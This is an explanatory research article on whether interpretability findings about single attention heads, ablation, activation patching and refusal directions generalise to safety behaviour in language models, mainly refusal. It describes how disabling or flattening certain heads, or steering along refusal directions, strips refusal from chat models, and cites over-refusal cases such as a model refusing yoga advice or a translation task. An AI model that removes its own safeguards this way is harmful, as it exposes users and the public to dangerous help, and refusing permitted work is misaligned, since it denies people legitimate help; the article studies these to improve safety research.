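# Do interpretability findings about single model components generalise to safety-relevant behaviour?

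## What does it mean to find a safety behaviour in one part of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of this work studies large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of it is motivated by safety. Researchers want to know why a model refuses to help with a crime, why it sometimes flatters users, and whether it could deceive them. Some of the answers involve a surprisingly small part of the model. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that disabling a single attention head made a chat model answer many harmful requests it had previously refused.

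A component is a part of a network that the architecture fixes in advance, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. A localised finding is a claim that a particular component, or a small set of them, is responsible for a behaviour in a particular model. How much we can infer from such a finding about other prompts, other models, or whether a system is safe depends on what the experimenters did to the component and what they measured afterwards.

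### Why researchers can study one head alone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and uses these vectors to predict the next token. Then it adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its own output to it. In symbols, if $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

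$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part of the layer has added its share. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Only attention moves information between positions. When a model reads "Help me forge a prescription", the stream at the last token can reflect the word "forge" only because some attention head carried information about it there. Each layer has several heads in parallel. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta used in many of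 these experiments, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads in total.

A head does its work in a few steps. At position $t$ it assigns a weight $A_{t,s}$ to each position $s$ up to and including $t$, and these weights sum to one. It then averages a transformed copy of the stream at those positions, using the weights, to get a result vector $r_t = \sum_s A_{t,s} W_V h_s$. Textbooks usually describe what follows as a joint operation: stack the result vectors of all $n$ heads into one long vector and multiply it by an output matrix $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that if one cuts $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, the joint operation falls apart into a sum:

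$$\mathrm{Attn}(h)_t = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^n \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r_t^1 \\ \vdots \\ r_t^n \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_O^i \, r_t^i$$

Each head contributes exactly one term. An experimenter can delete one head's term without changing any other term in that layer, so it is meaningful to speak of what a single head adds.

However, the terms are independent only within the layer. Later layers take the whole sum as their input, so deleting a term changes what they compute. Sometimes they partly compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. The formulas also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that one can fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights, which makes the additive picture a good approximation for a given input.

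### The tools, with one refusal as the example

Suppose the model receives the forgery request and answers "I cannot help". The bluntest way to find out what produced that answer is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution, run the same request again and measure what changes. They may set an attention head's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many inputs, which keeps the rest of the network closer to its normal conditions. If the model now complies, the head mattered to the refusal, at least for this request.

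Activation patching swaps activity instead of deleting it. The researchers run the model on a harmless twin of the request, say "Help me renew a prescription", record the head's output, and insert that record into the run on the forgery request. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, Barez and colleagues write the effect as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

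where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the inserted activity and $M$ is some number computed from the output. If $M$ is the probability that the answer opens with "I cannot", and patching one head lowers it from 0.95 to 0.60 (invented figures), the head scores 0.35. Ablation fits the same formula, with zero or an average as the inserted activity. The choice of $M$ is the experimenter's, and so is the choice of inputs.

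A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's recorded activity to predict some property, here whether the request is harmful. Probing does not change the model. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the model may not use it there.

A direction is a line in the space of a model's possible activity along which a concept varies. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the average residual stream over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the stream made models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, refused and said the poses could be dangerous.

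A feature is a learned pattern of activity that is meant to represent one concept, such as forgery. Researchers look for features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together perform a task. A circuit for the forgery refusal might include a head that carries "forge" to the end of the prompt, a later MLP layer that reacts to it, and the connection between them.

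A model learns its directions and features, while its heads and neurons are parts of the architecture its designers chose. The two do not correspond one to one, because many heads can write to the residual stream along the same direction, and each can also write along others. Finding "the refusal direction" therefore does not identify a head responsible for refusal.

There may be no single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability or lack of detail in the question. But steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing, so they probably share some mechanisms. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across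 languages, summarises other work that found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. That work also found that recognising harm and refusing are separable inside the model. Under some jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), the refusal disappears while the internal sign that the request is harmful remains.

### Why so much of the evidence is about refusal

Safety-relevant behaviour is a loose category that includes refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception (making statements that mislead someone about what the model's internal state indicates is true). Many safety researchers worry most about deception, but research on single components focuses heavily on refusal, mostly because it is convenient to study.

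Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so experimenters can easily produce refusals to study. The opening words usually show whether an answer is a refusal, which suits existing interpretability methods. Barez and colleagues note that most techniques for finding circuits explain the choice of one particular token and struggle with behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. Refusals are also easy to score because their wording is similar. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

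Sycophancy has no such phrase. To detect it, researchers have to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes. To detect deception, they need independent evidence of what the model internally represents as true, and getting that evidence is itself a research problem.

String matching can mislead in ablation studies in particular, because a model damaged so badly by ablation that it babbles will not say "I'm sorry" and will count as having stopped refusing. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a classifier that judged whether the answer was harmful. Many studies combine such judgements into an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The rate is only as accurate as those judgements. In an ablation study, the "attack" is the ablation itself.

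### Induction heads, the model success

The best reason to expect that single attention heads can have intelligible functions comes from a behaviour unrelated to safety. If the name "Marta Kowalczyk" appears once in a text, a language model will tend to predict "Kowalczyk" when "Marta" appears again. Elhage and colleagues traced this copying to a pair of heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer adds information to each token about the token before it. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, uses this information to attend to the token that previously followed "Marta" and raise its probability. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

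Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, followed 34 transformers through training and carried out more than 50,000 head ablations. They hypothesised that these heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's general tendency to predict better as it sees more of a text. Part of their evidence was that the heads form early in training, during the same brief period when in-context learning improves sharply. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

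"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

The narrow claim has held up well. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the models' predictions on synthetic token sequences fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little or no difference.

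The broad claim has held up less well. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Ablating induction heads initially seemed to reduce accuracy, but the two kinds of head are correlated, and some heads score highly as both. When the researchers ablated induction heads but kept the strongest function vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did from ablating random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

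The result also depended on the metric. When measured as Olsson and colleagues had done, by the difference in prediction error between an early and a late token, ablating induction heads still had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with size. The original ablations were therefore sound, but they did not support the generalisation that many readers drew from them. If readers can overgeneralise from findings about the best-understood heads in the field, on a task that can be scored exactly, claims about safety heads deserve at least as much suspicion.

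### Sideways and upwards

People overextended the induction result by applying it from small models to large ones, and by treating a cause of copying as the mechanism of in-context learning. Findings about safety components are easy to overextend in both ways.

Suppose ablating one head makes a 7-billion-parameter chat model comply with half of a list of 100 harmful requests in English. The sideways inference extends this finding to another setting. For example, the head might also matter when the request is in Polish, inside a role-play or in a photograph. It might matter for sycophancy, or its counterpart in another company's model might do the same job. A finding transfers when it holds in a setting outside the experiment that produced it. The original experiment cannot establish this because it measured only an average over 100 prompts in one model.

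The upward inference makes a stronger claim about the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides this inference into steps that researchers tend to treat as one. A probe can read out information that the model may not use in its computation. Even when a component does contribute to the computation, it may have any of several functions. If removing an attention head stops the model from refusing, for example, that head might detect harm, pass on a judgement made elsewhere in the model, or only help to produce the word "cannot". Knowing what each component does still doesn't explain how the components depend on one another.

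Good scores alone do not resolve these problems, because a description can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly and still identify a correlate rather than the cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a 2026 position paper, objects that researchers often report how faithfully a description reproduces behaviour as though this showed that the described mechanism causes it.

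In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example to show what each kind of evidence supports. If activity in a layer predicts refusal, researchers can claim only that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activity changes refusal, they can claim that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. Even if they could show that a certain change would have made the model refuse on an occasion when it was jailbroken, the finding would apply only to that occasion.

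The claim that a system is safe is the strongest of these claims, and it differs in kind from the weaker ones. It covers all the inputs the system will meet, including those designed to break it, so it depends on every route by which the model could produce a harmful answer. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance. That may be a good result for a scientist studying how refusal works, but it may not be enough to certify a system, because the unexplained variance may well include the harmful behaviour.

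A developer who wants a monitor that flags harmful requests may not care what an attention head computes, provided the monitor works. Joshi and colleagues treat this pragmatic attitude as reasonable, and as one that causal analysis can complement. But without an account of why the monitor works, the developer has little basis for predicting where it will stop working, and has to rely entirely on evidence from testing it in other settings.

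In a more hopeful case, one of the two inferences can hold even though the other fails. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm behind a task stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. If refusal is like that, a description of what a set of heads does could transfer well even if the list of heads does not. That would help researchers understand refusal, but it would be much less useful to anyone who had built a safeguard around the heads themselves.

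## How strong is the evidence that a few attention heads control refusal?

Zhou and colleagues make the boldest version of the claim in an ICLR 2025 oral paper. They disabled one attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat, changing 0.006 per cent of its parameters, and the model answered 16 times as many harmful requests. The effect is probably not a fluke, but it depends on disabling the head in one particular way. Later experiments with other methods and newer models mostly find that a single head has little effect on refusal, and there is better evidence that groups of heads control it.

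### How the search worked

Zhou and colleagues estimate that disabling each of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 heads in turn and generating full answers to a set of harmful requests would take about 850 hours on one GPU. They designed a score that needs no generated answers, which cut the search to six hours.

They named the score Ships (Safety Head Important Score). For a single request $q$ and head $h$, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the head:

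$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_{-h}\big) = \sum_v p(v \mid q)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid q)}{p_{-h}(v \mid q)}$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible tokens and $p_{-h}$ gives the probabilities with the head disabled. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if disabling the head leaves the probabilities unchanged, and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different.

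In an invented example, a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the start of "I cannot help", 0.05 to "Sure" and 0.05 to a meaningless token. Disabling a head lowers "I" to 0.40 and moves the difference to "Sure". The head's Ships score, using natural logarithms, is 0.61, and it would be the same if the difference went to the meaningless token instead. Ships therefore measures how much disabling a head changes the start of the answer, but not whether the change makes compliance more likely. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals of different harmful requests are very similar and most heads are redundant, so a departure from the usual refusal is probably towards compliance. This is a reasonable guess, but confirming it requires checking the answers the model generates.

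A second version of Ships covers a whole dataset, to find heads that matter across many requests. The researchers record the activity of the top layer for every harmful request and stack the resulting vectors into a matrix $M$. Singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, rewrites this matrix as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation each one accounts for. The first $r$ columns of $U$ show how strongly each request expresses the $r$ leading patterns. The researchers compute these columns for the intact model and again without the head, and add up the principal angles between the two sets:

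$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q,h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\arccos \sigma_i\big(U_r^{\top}U_{r,-h}\big)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the product. If the head made no difference to the leading patterns, every angle is zero. An angle of 90 degrees means that part of the old set has no counterpart in the new one. This version, too, measures the size of a change and ignores its direction.

Heads may also work together. To find such groups, the researchers wrote a greedy search called Sahara (Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm). It disables the head with the highest dataset score, looks for the head that adds most to the effect when disabled as well, and repeats, usually stopping at five heads or fewer. Finding a group of three this way takes about 3,000 evaluations, whereas testing every possible group of three would take over 178 million. But if two heads back each other up, so that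 disabling either one alone changes nothing, neither will score highly and the search may never try them together.

### What happened to refusals

The researchers then generated answers of up to 128 tokens to requests from three public datasets, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. Disabling the top-scoring head raised the average attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat. In Vicuna-7b, another chat model built on the same Llama 2 base, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

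In this experiment the researchers chose the head separately for each request, so "one head" could mean a different head each time. The dataset version of the score avoids this problem by selecting the same heads for every request. Disabling one fixed head raised Llama-2's rate by 0.63 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.58 on JailbreakBench. Disabling three fixed heads, which together contain about 0.018 per cent of the parameters, raised it by 0.72 and 0.68. The gain shrank with four or five heads because the model began to produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as a failed attack.

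Two checks suggest that these heads are special. The researchers disabled each of the 1,024 heads on its own and found that most had a negligible effect on refusals, so disturbing just any head does not do the damage. And the model's scores on five standard tests of comprehension and reasoning fell little, typically less than they fall under two common methods of pruning, in which engineers delete weights to make a model smaller. (The tests ask for a choice between given answers, so they would probably not reveal damage to longer writing.)

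*ASGuard* (2025) repeated the Sahara search with its default settings and found safety-relevant heads scattered across early and late layers. But it counted every head that scored above zero as safety-relevant, a low threshold, so a few heads could still score much higher than the rest.

In these experiments, the researchers counted an "attack" as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. The list includes words like "However" and "illegal", which can easily occur in a harmful answer, so some harmful answers could be counted as refusals. The researchers also counted very short and repetitive answers as harmless. But the success rate does not measure whether the remaining answers would help anyone do harm.

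The prompt format makes more difference. The headline figures come from a plain question-and-answer template, which the researchers chose to exclude anything the model had learned about its chat format during safety training. People would normally use Llama-2-7b-chat in its official format with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. In that format, the intact model answered none of the harmful requests, and the model without the safety head answered a little over 30 per cent. That is still a striking effect for one head, but it is about half the headline effect.

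The head affects more than the opening words of an answer. Ships can't show this because it is based only on the next token, so Zhou and colleagues tested it by making the model's answers start with an agreeable phrase. The intact model still avoided harm in most cases, often by correcting itself partway through, and its attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct was 0.35. Disabling the head as well raised the rate to 0.75.

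### Corrupting a head and silencing it

All these figures come from one way of disabling a head. Zhou and colleagues flattened the head's attention weights to $A_{t,s} = 1/t$, so that it attends equally to every token so far and outputs an unweighted average. They also tried leaving the attention weights alone and shrinking the head's output to almost nothing, which is equivalent to the ordinary ablation that most earlier studies used.

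The results were very different. The table shows how the attack success rate changed when the researchers disabled fixed groups of one to five heads.

| Model and method | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, attention flattened | +0.63 to +0.72 | +0.58 to +0.68 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, output shrunk | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7b, attention flattened | +0.09 to +0.15 | +0.24 to +0.41 |
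| Vicuna-7b, output shrunk | +0.10 to +0.16 | +0.04 to +0.16 |

The two methods also disagreed about which heads mattered. In Llama-2, their lists of the ten highest-scoring heads barely overlapped.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information from the request, and that flattening stops them from picking out what makes it harmful. They attribute the weak effect of shrinking to redundancy, since other parts of the model may make up for a missing contribution. This may well be right. But Llama-2 kept refusing even when a head's contribution was shrunk almost to nothing, which rules out the most natural reading of the headline claim, that the model refuses because of what one head adds to the residual stream.

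Flattening, by contrast, leaves the head writing to the stream, but it now writes an average of the whole prompt, which later layers use as they would its normal output. This misleading input could disrupt refusal even if the model would still refuse with the head removed. Flattening most other heads had no effect, so refusal in Llama-2 must be unusually sensitive to what this head writes, but that is a weaker claim than that the head controls refusal.

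When the researchers chose heads separately for each request, shrinking three of them raised Llama-2's rate by 0.32 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.41 on JailbreakBench. Shrinking one head added only 0.07 and 0.03. The outputs of small groups therefore matter for particular requests, though no fixed group seems to matter for all of them. In Vicuna, the contrast between the methods disappears on MaliciousInstruct. Vicuna refuses less reliably to begin with, so it may have less redundancy, but that is a guess.

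### What the base model's attention already does

Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights of an aligned chat model with those of the base model, which had not been through safety training, and kept all the other weights. The hybrid refused nearly as reliably as the aligned model. If safety training had stored refusal in a few heads, this swap should have removed it.

So refusal hardly depends on whatever safety training changed in the attention weights. The changes that made the model refuse must lie mostly in the other weights, chiefly those of the MLP layers. The heads apparently learned what they contribute to refusal during pre-training. Zhou and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. My best guess is that the heads pick out what a request is about and carry that information to the position where the answer begins, which a model has to do for harmless requests as well.

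A side experiment by Zhou and colleagues fits this account. They gave the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which have had no safety training, a prompt with safety instructions. The models refused nearly every harmful request, so they could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Flattening one attention head in Llama-2 can break refusal, but weight swaps, which show what training altered, suggest that safety training put little of the refusal behaviour in that head. The damage from flattening therefore shows that refusal can be disrupted at that head, but not that safety training put it there.

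*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) swapped weights in the opposite direction, from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts. In two pairs of models, the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as the attention weights did on every benchmark of malicious requests. Moving a selected subset of MLP blocks could give a better balance of safety and usefulness than moving all of them, so the blocks do not each contribute a fixed share of the refusal.

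*SafeEvo* (2026) found working refusal circuits in base models before any safety training, which supports the idea that pre-training supplies much of the machinery for refusal. But the circuits changed once safety training started. In Llama-3-8B, the circuit after several training steps had a similarity of only about 0.60 to the base model's circuit, so a list of components made before safety training would soon have been partly out of date.

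### Swapping a head's signal

If one attention head controlled refusal by itself, then replacing its output on a refused prompt with its output on an answered prompt should make the model comply. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They mainly studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate task because the text sounds dangerous. One example is a request to translate a question about making chlorine gas. They paired prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, patched one head's output at the last token from the answered prompt into the refused one, and checked whether the model still refused.

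Individual heads rarely flipped a refusal. The three strongest each flipped 3 of 49 over-refusals (6.1 per cent), and none of the 15 heads flipped any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests.

Ten trials are too few to show that harmful refusals are harder to flip by patching than over-refusals. If a head flipped harmful refusals at the same rate of 6.1 per cent, ten trials would still produce no flips 53 per cent of the time. Even a head that flipped a quarter of them would produce no flips about 6 per cent of the time. The experiment does make it very unlikely that any of these heads could flip most harmful refusals, because at a true rate of 60 per cent the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in 10,000. Maskey and colleagues treat the patching results as indicative, not as precise estimates.

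These results are compatible with the large effect in Llama-2, because the models and their safety training differ. Maskey and colleagues also patched only the last token, so they would have missed a head that affects refusal through earlier tokens, whereas flattening affects every position.

The experiments also test different things. Removing a component tests whether refusal depends on it, while patching in a signal from an answered prompt tests whether that signal alone is enough to produce compliance when the rest of the network is still responding to the original request. A head can be necessary for refusal even if patching it alone doesn't reverse the decision, because other heads still carry information that the request is harmful.

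The two studies partly agree: shrinking a single head's output had very little effect, and so did patching in a normal output from another prompt. Neither intervention feeds the later layers a scrambled signal. The large single-head effect appears only under flattening.

Maskey and colleagues suspect that refusal is distributed over several layers. When they steered the whole residual stream at one late layer, over-refusal fell from 55 to about 18 per cent. This also supports their view, because a signal can be strong in the stream even if each head contributes only a little to it.

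### Evidence from newer models

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b date from 2023 and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, so all three are old by the standards of the field. The most direct test on a 2025 model comes from *How Alignment Routes*, in which Frank (2026) studied how models go from recognising a sensitive request to refusing it. Frank found a similar arrangement in three small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B. A head partway through the network, which Frank calls a gate, influences several later heads, and these strengthen the push towards refusal.

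To test whether this affects the answers a model gives, Frank ablated different sets of heads in Phi-4-mini. Two people who did not know which set had been ablated then labelled 33 responses per condition.

| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven in a later layer | 30 |
| Ten across several layers | 8 |
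| 26 in an older, mixed selection | 14 |

With samples this small, the gate alone might account for a drop of up to 15 percentage points, but hardly for one of 60. The effect of disabling ten heads is much too large to be chance. Frank did not test ten random heads for comparison, so part of the effect could come from disabling that many at once. Disabling the 26-head selection had a smaller effect, which is evidence against this explanation. The raters judged only whether each response was a refusal, not how useful the other responses would have been to someone with bad intentions.

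The group result did not hold in Gemma-2-2B, where ablating all the selected bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29. Disabling the gate had still measurably weakened the later heads, so a component can clearly affect other components while barely changing the model's answer.

Frank tested Qwen3-8B on politically sensitive prompts and found that the gate had only a small effect. Patching in the gate's activity from a matched harmless prompt closed 1.13 per cent of the gap in how likely the model was to give an ordinary answer. Patching the other way round opened 0.34 per cent of the gap. None of 10,000 randomised comparisons produced a joint effect as large, so the effect is almost certainly real, but it is too small to call control. Frank also compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In every pair, the strongest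 single head had less effect in the larger model.

Other studies also suggest that refusal depends on groups of heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that Llama-3 gave detailed harmful answers once 50 heads were disabled, and proposes training that spreads refusal over more heads. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined what each head in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contributes to the decision to refuse. It describes refusal in that model as distributed, with no single component controlling it.

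When a model that can reason before it answers has its reasoning turned off, the prompt format leaves an empty space where the reasoning would have gone. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found heads that attend strongly to that space when the request is harmful. Ablating them lowered refusal more than ablating random heads did, though refusal was measured by a probe's score, not by counting refused requests. Llama-2's prompts have no such space, so it cannot have exact counterparts of these heads.

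*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal, and ablating 3 per cent of them brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10 per cent. It also notes that self-repair limits what ablation can achieve. If refusal depends on a balance between heads that promote it and heads that suppress it, a list of safety heads covers only those that promote it, and the effect of removing one will depend on how strongly the other heads are promoting or suppressing refusal at the time.

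## When does removing a head show that it causes a behaviour?

Most of the evidence that attention heads control refusal comes from removal experiments, in which researchers conclude that a head caused refusals if the model stops refusing without it. These experiments can make a head look more important than it is if the experimenter's code removed something else, or if the removal damaged the model in general. They can make a head look unimportant if later layers compensated for the loss, or if the score could not register the change.

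Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked several of these possibilities on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. In the main task, the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang generated 200 such sequences, using half to choose heads and the other half for testing. The task is unrelated to safety, but it has exactly one correct answer, so mistakes in the method are easier to spot than in a study of refusal.

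### Removing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's twelve heads produces a result vector of 64 numbers. The output matrix $W_O$ turns the combined 768 numbers into the 768 that the layer adds to the residual stream. An experimenter who wants to remove one head has to zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication, because afterwards each of the 768 numbers can contain something from all twelve heads.

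It is easy to intervene too late, because an attention block returns only its finished output. A programmer can zero the first 64 numbers of that output and believe that the first head is gone. The code runs without an error, since both lists have the same length. An invented layer with two heads, each producing a single number, shows the difference:

$$W_O\, r = \begin{bmatrix}1 & 2\\ 1 & -1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3\\ 1\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}5\\ 2\end{bmatrix}$$

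Replacing the 3 with 0 properly removes the first head and gives an output of (2, −1). Setting the first number of the output to 0 instead gives (0, 2), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang ranked all 144 heads by both methods. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again shared no heads. A ranking made with the faulty method therefore gives almost no information about which heads matter.

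Huang found the error in existing code that nobody had audited. It is unknown how many published rankings it affects. Researchers can rule it out with a short automated test that checks whether the intervention zeroes the chosen head's values at the input to $W_O$ and changes nothing else there.

### Scores with no room to move

With no heads removed, GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying sequences right, but none of the sums in a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Accuracy on the sums cannot fall further, so it cannot be used to detect damage from removing a head (a floor effect). Accuracy on the copying task is near the ceiling and can fall, but only if the damage is large enough to make a different word the model's top prediction.

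Huang therefore scored the heads by the log-probability of the correct answer, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, measured in units called nats. On the copying task the average was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 44 per cent. A loss of 0.41 nats would lower this to about 29 per cent. If every other word were still less likely than the correct answer, the model would still pick the correct answer and its accuracy would not change.

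Refusal rates can also miss a head's contribution. Llama-2-7b-chat in its official format and Phi-4-mini both refuse every harmful request before any head is removed. If removing a head lowered the probability of a refusal's first word from 99.9 to 70 per cent, a model that always picks the most likely next token would still refuse every time. So when the refusal rate in such a model doesn't change, the head may still have contributed to the refusals.

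### Random heads as a yardstick

Huang removed each head on its own and selected the five whose removal raised the loss most on the first half of the sequences. On the second half, removing one of these heads raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and averaged their effects in the same way, which gave a mean of 0.029 nats. Because some layers are more sensitive than others whichever head is removed, Huang also drew 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set but excluded the selected heads. Their mean was 0.051 nats.

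None of the 2,000 control sets reached 0.412. The p-value is the chance of doing at least this well if the selected heads were no different from the controls, and Huang calculated it for each kind of control as

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

where $B$ is the number of draws and $k$ is how many of them match or beat the selected set. With $k = 0$ and $B = 1000$, $p$ is 1/1001, or about 0.001. The extra one is there because the selected set counts as a draw too. If it were just another random set, it would have the same chance of coming first as each of the other 1,000. No result from 1,000 draws can have a smaller p-value, so 0.001 doesn't tell us how far ahead the selected heads were. The spread of the controls does: 95 per cent of the random sets fell below 0.113 nats.

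This comparison is still a fairly weak test. The ranking of heads hardly differed between the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top five from one half were almost certain to beat random heads on the other. The comparison rules out luck in the choice of sequences, but the model could still need these heads for everything it does.

To test that, Huang subtracted the damage that the same removals did to addition from the damage they did to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing these heads did about 0.27 nats of damage to addition, roughly two-thirds of the damage it did to copying. About 8 per cent of random sets showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a single larger test, committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task. Removing the heads again damaged copying more than removing either set of controls did, but the difference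 between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

The five heads in GPT-2 small matter for copying, but there is no good evidence that they matter specifically for copying. Three of the five are in the first layer, which is too early for an induction head, so they probably do something basic that many tasks need. The evidence for a specific role was stronger in DistilGPT2, where the difference between tasks was 0.492 nats for the selected heads and 0.023 for random ones (p = 0.001).

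Refusal studies could use this design with little effort, replacing the sums with harmless requests. Frank's ten-head result in Phi-4-mini, which still lacks random controls, would be a good first test.

### Self-repair

Matched controls guard against overestimating a head's role, but self-repair causes researchers to underestimate it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers remove the layer and let the rest of the network respond.

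McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though a removal can also break later computations. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect.

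This invented example involves a refusal. Its numbers are contributions to the logit for "cannot", the score a model gives that word before it converts scores into probabilities.

| Source of the contribution | Head present | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| The head under study | +2.0 | 0 |
| A later neuron that dampens the head's signal | −1.0 | 0 |
| A second head | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Everything else | +4.8 | +4.8 |
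| Total | 6.0 | 5.7 |

The head has a direct effect of 2.0, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.3. An experimenter who looked only at the total would probably leave this head off the list.

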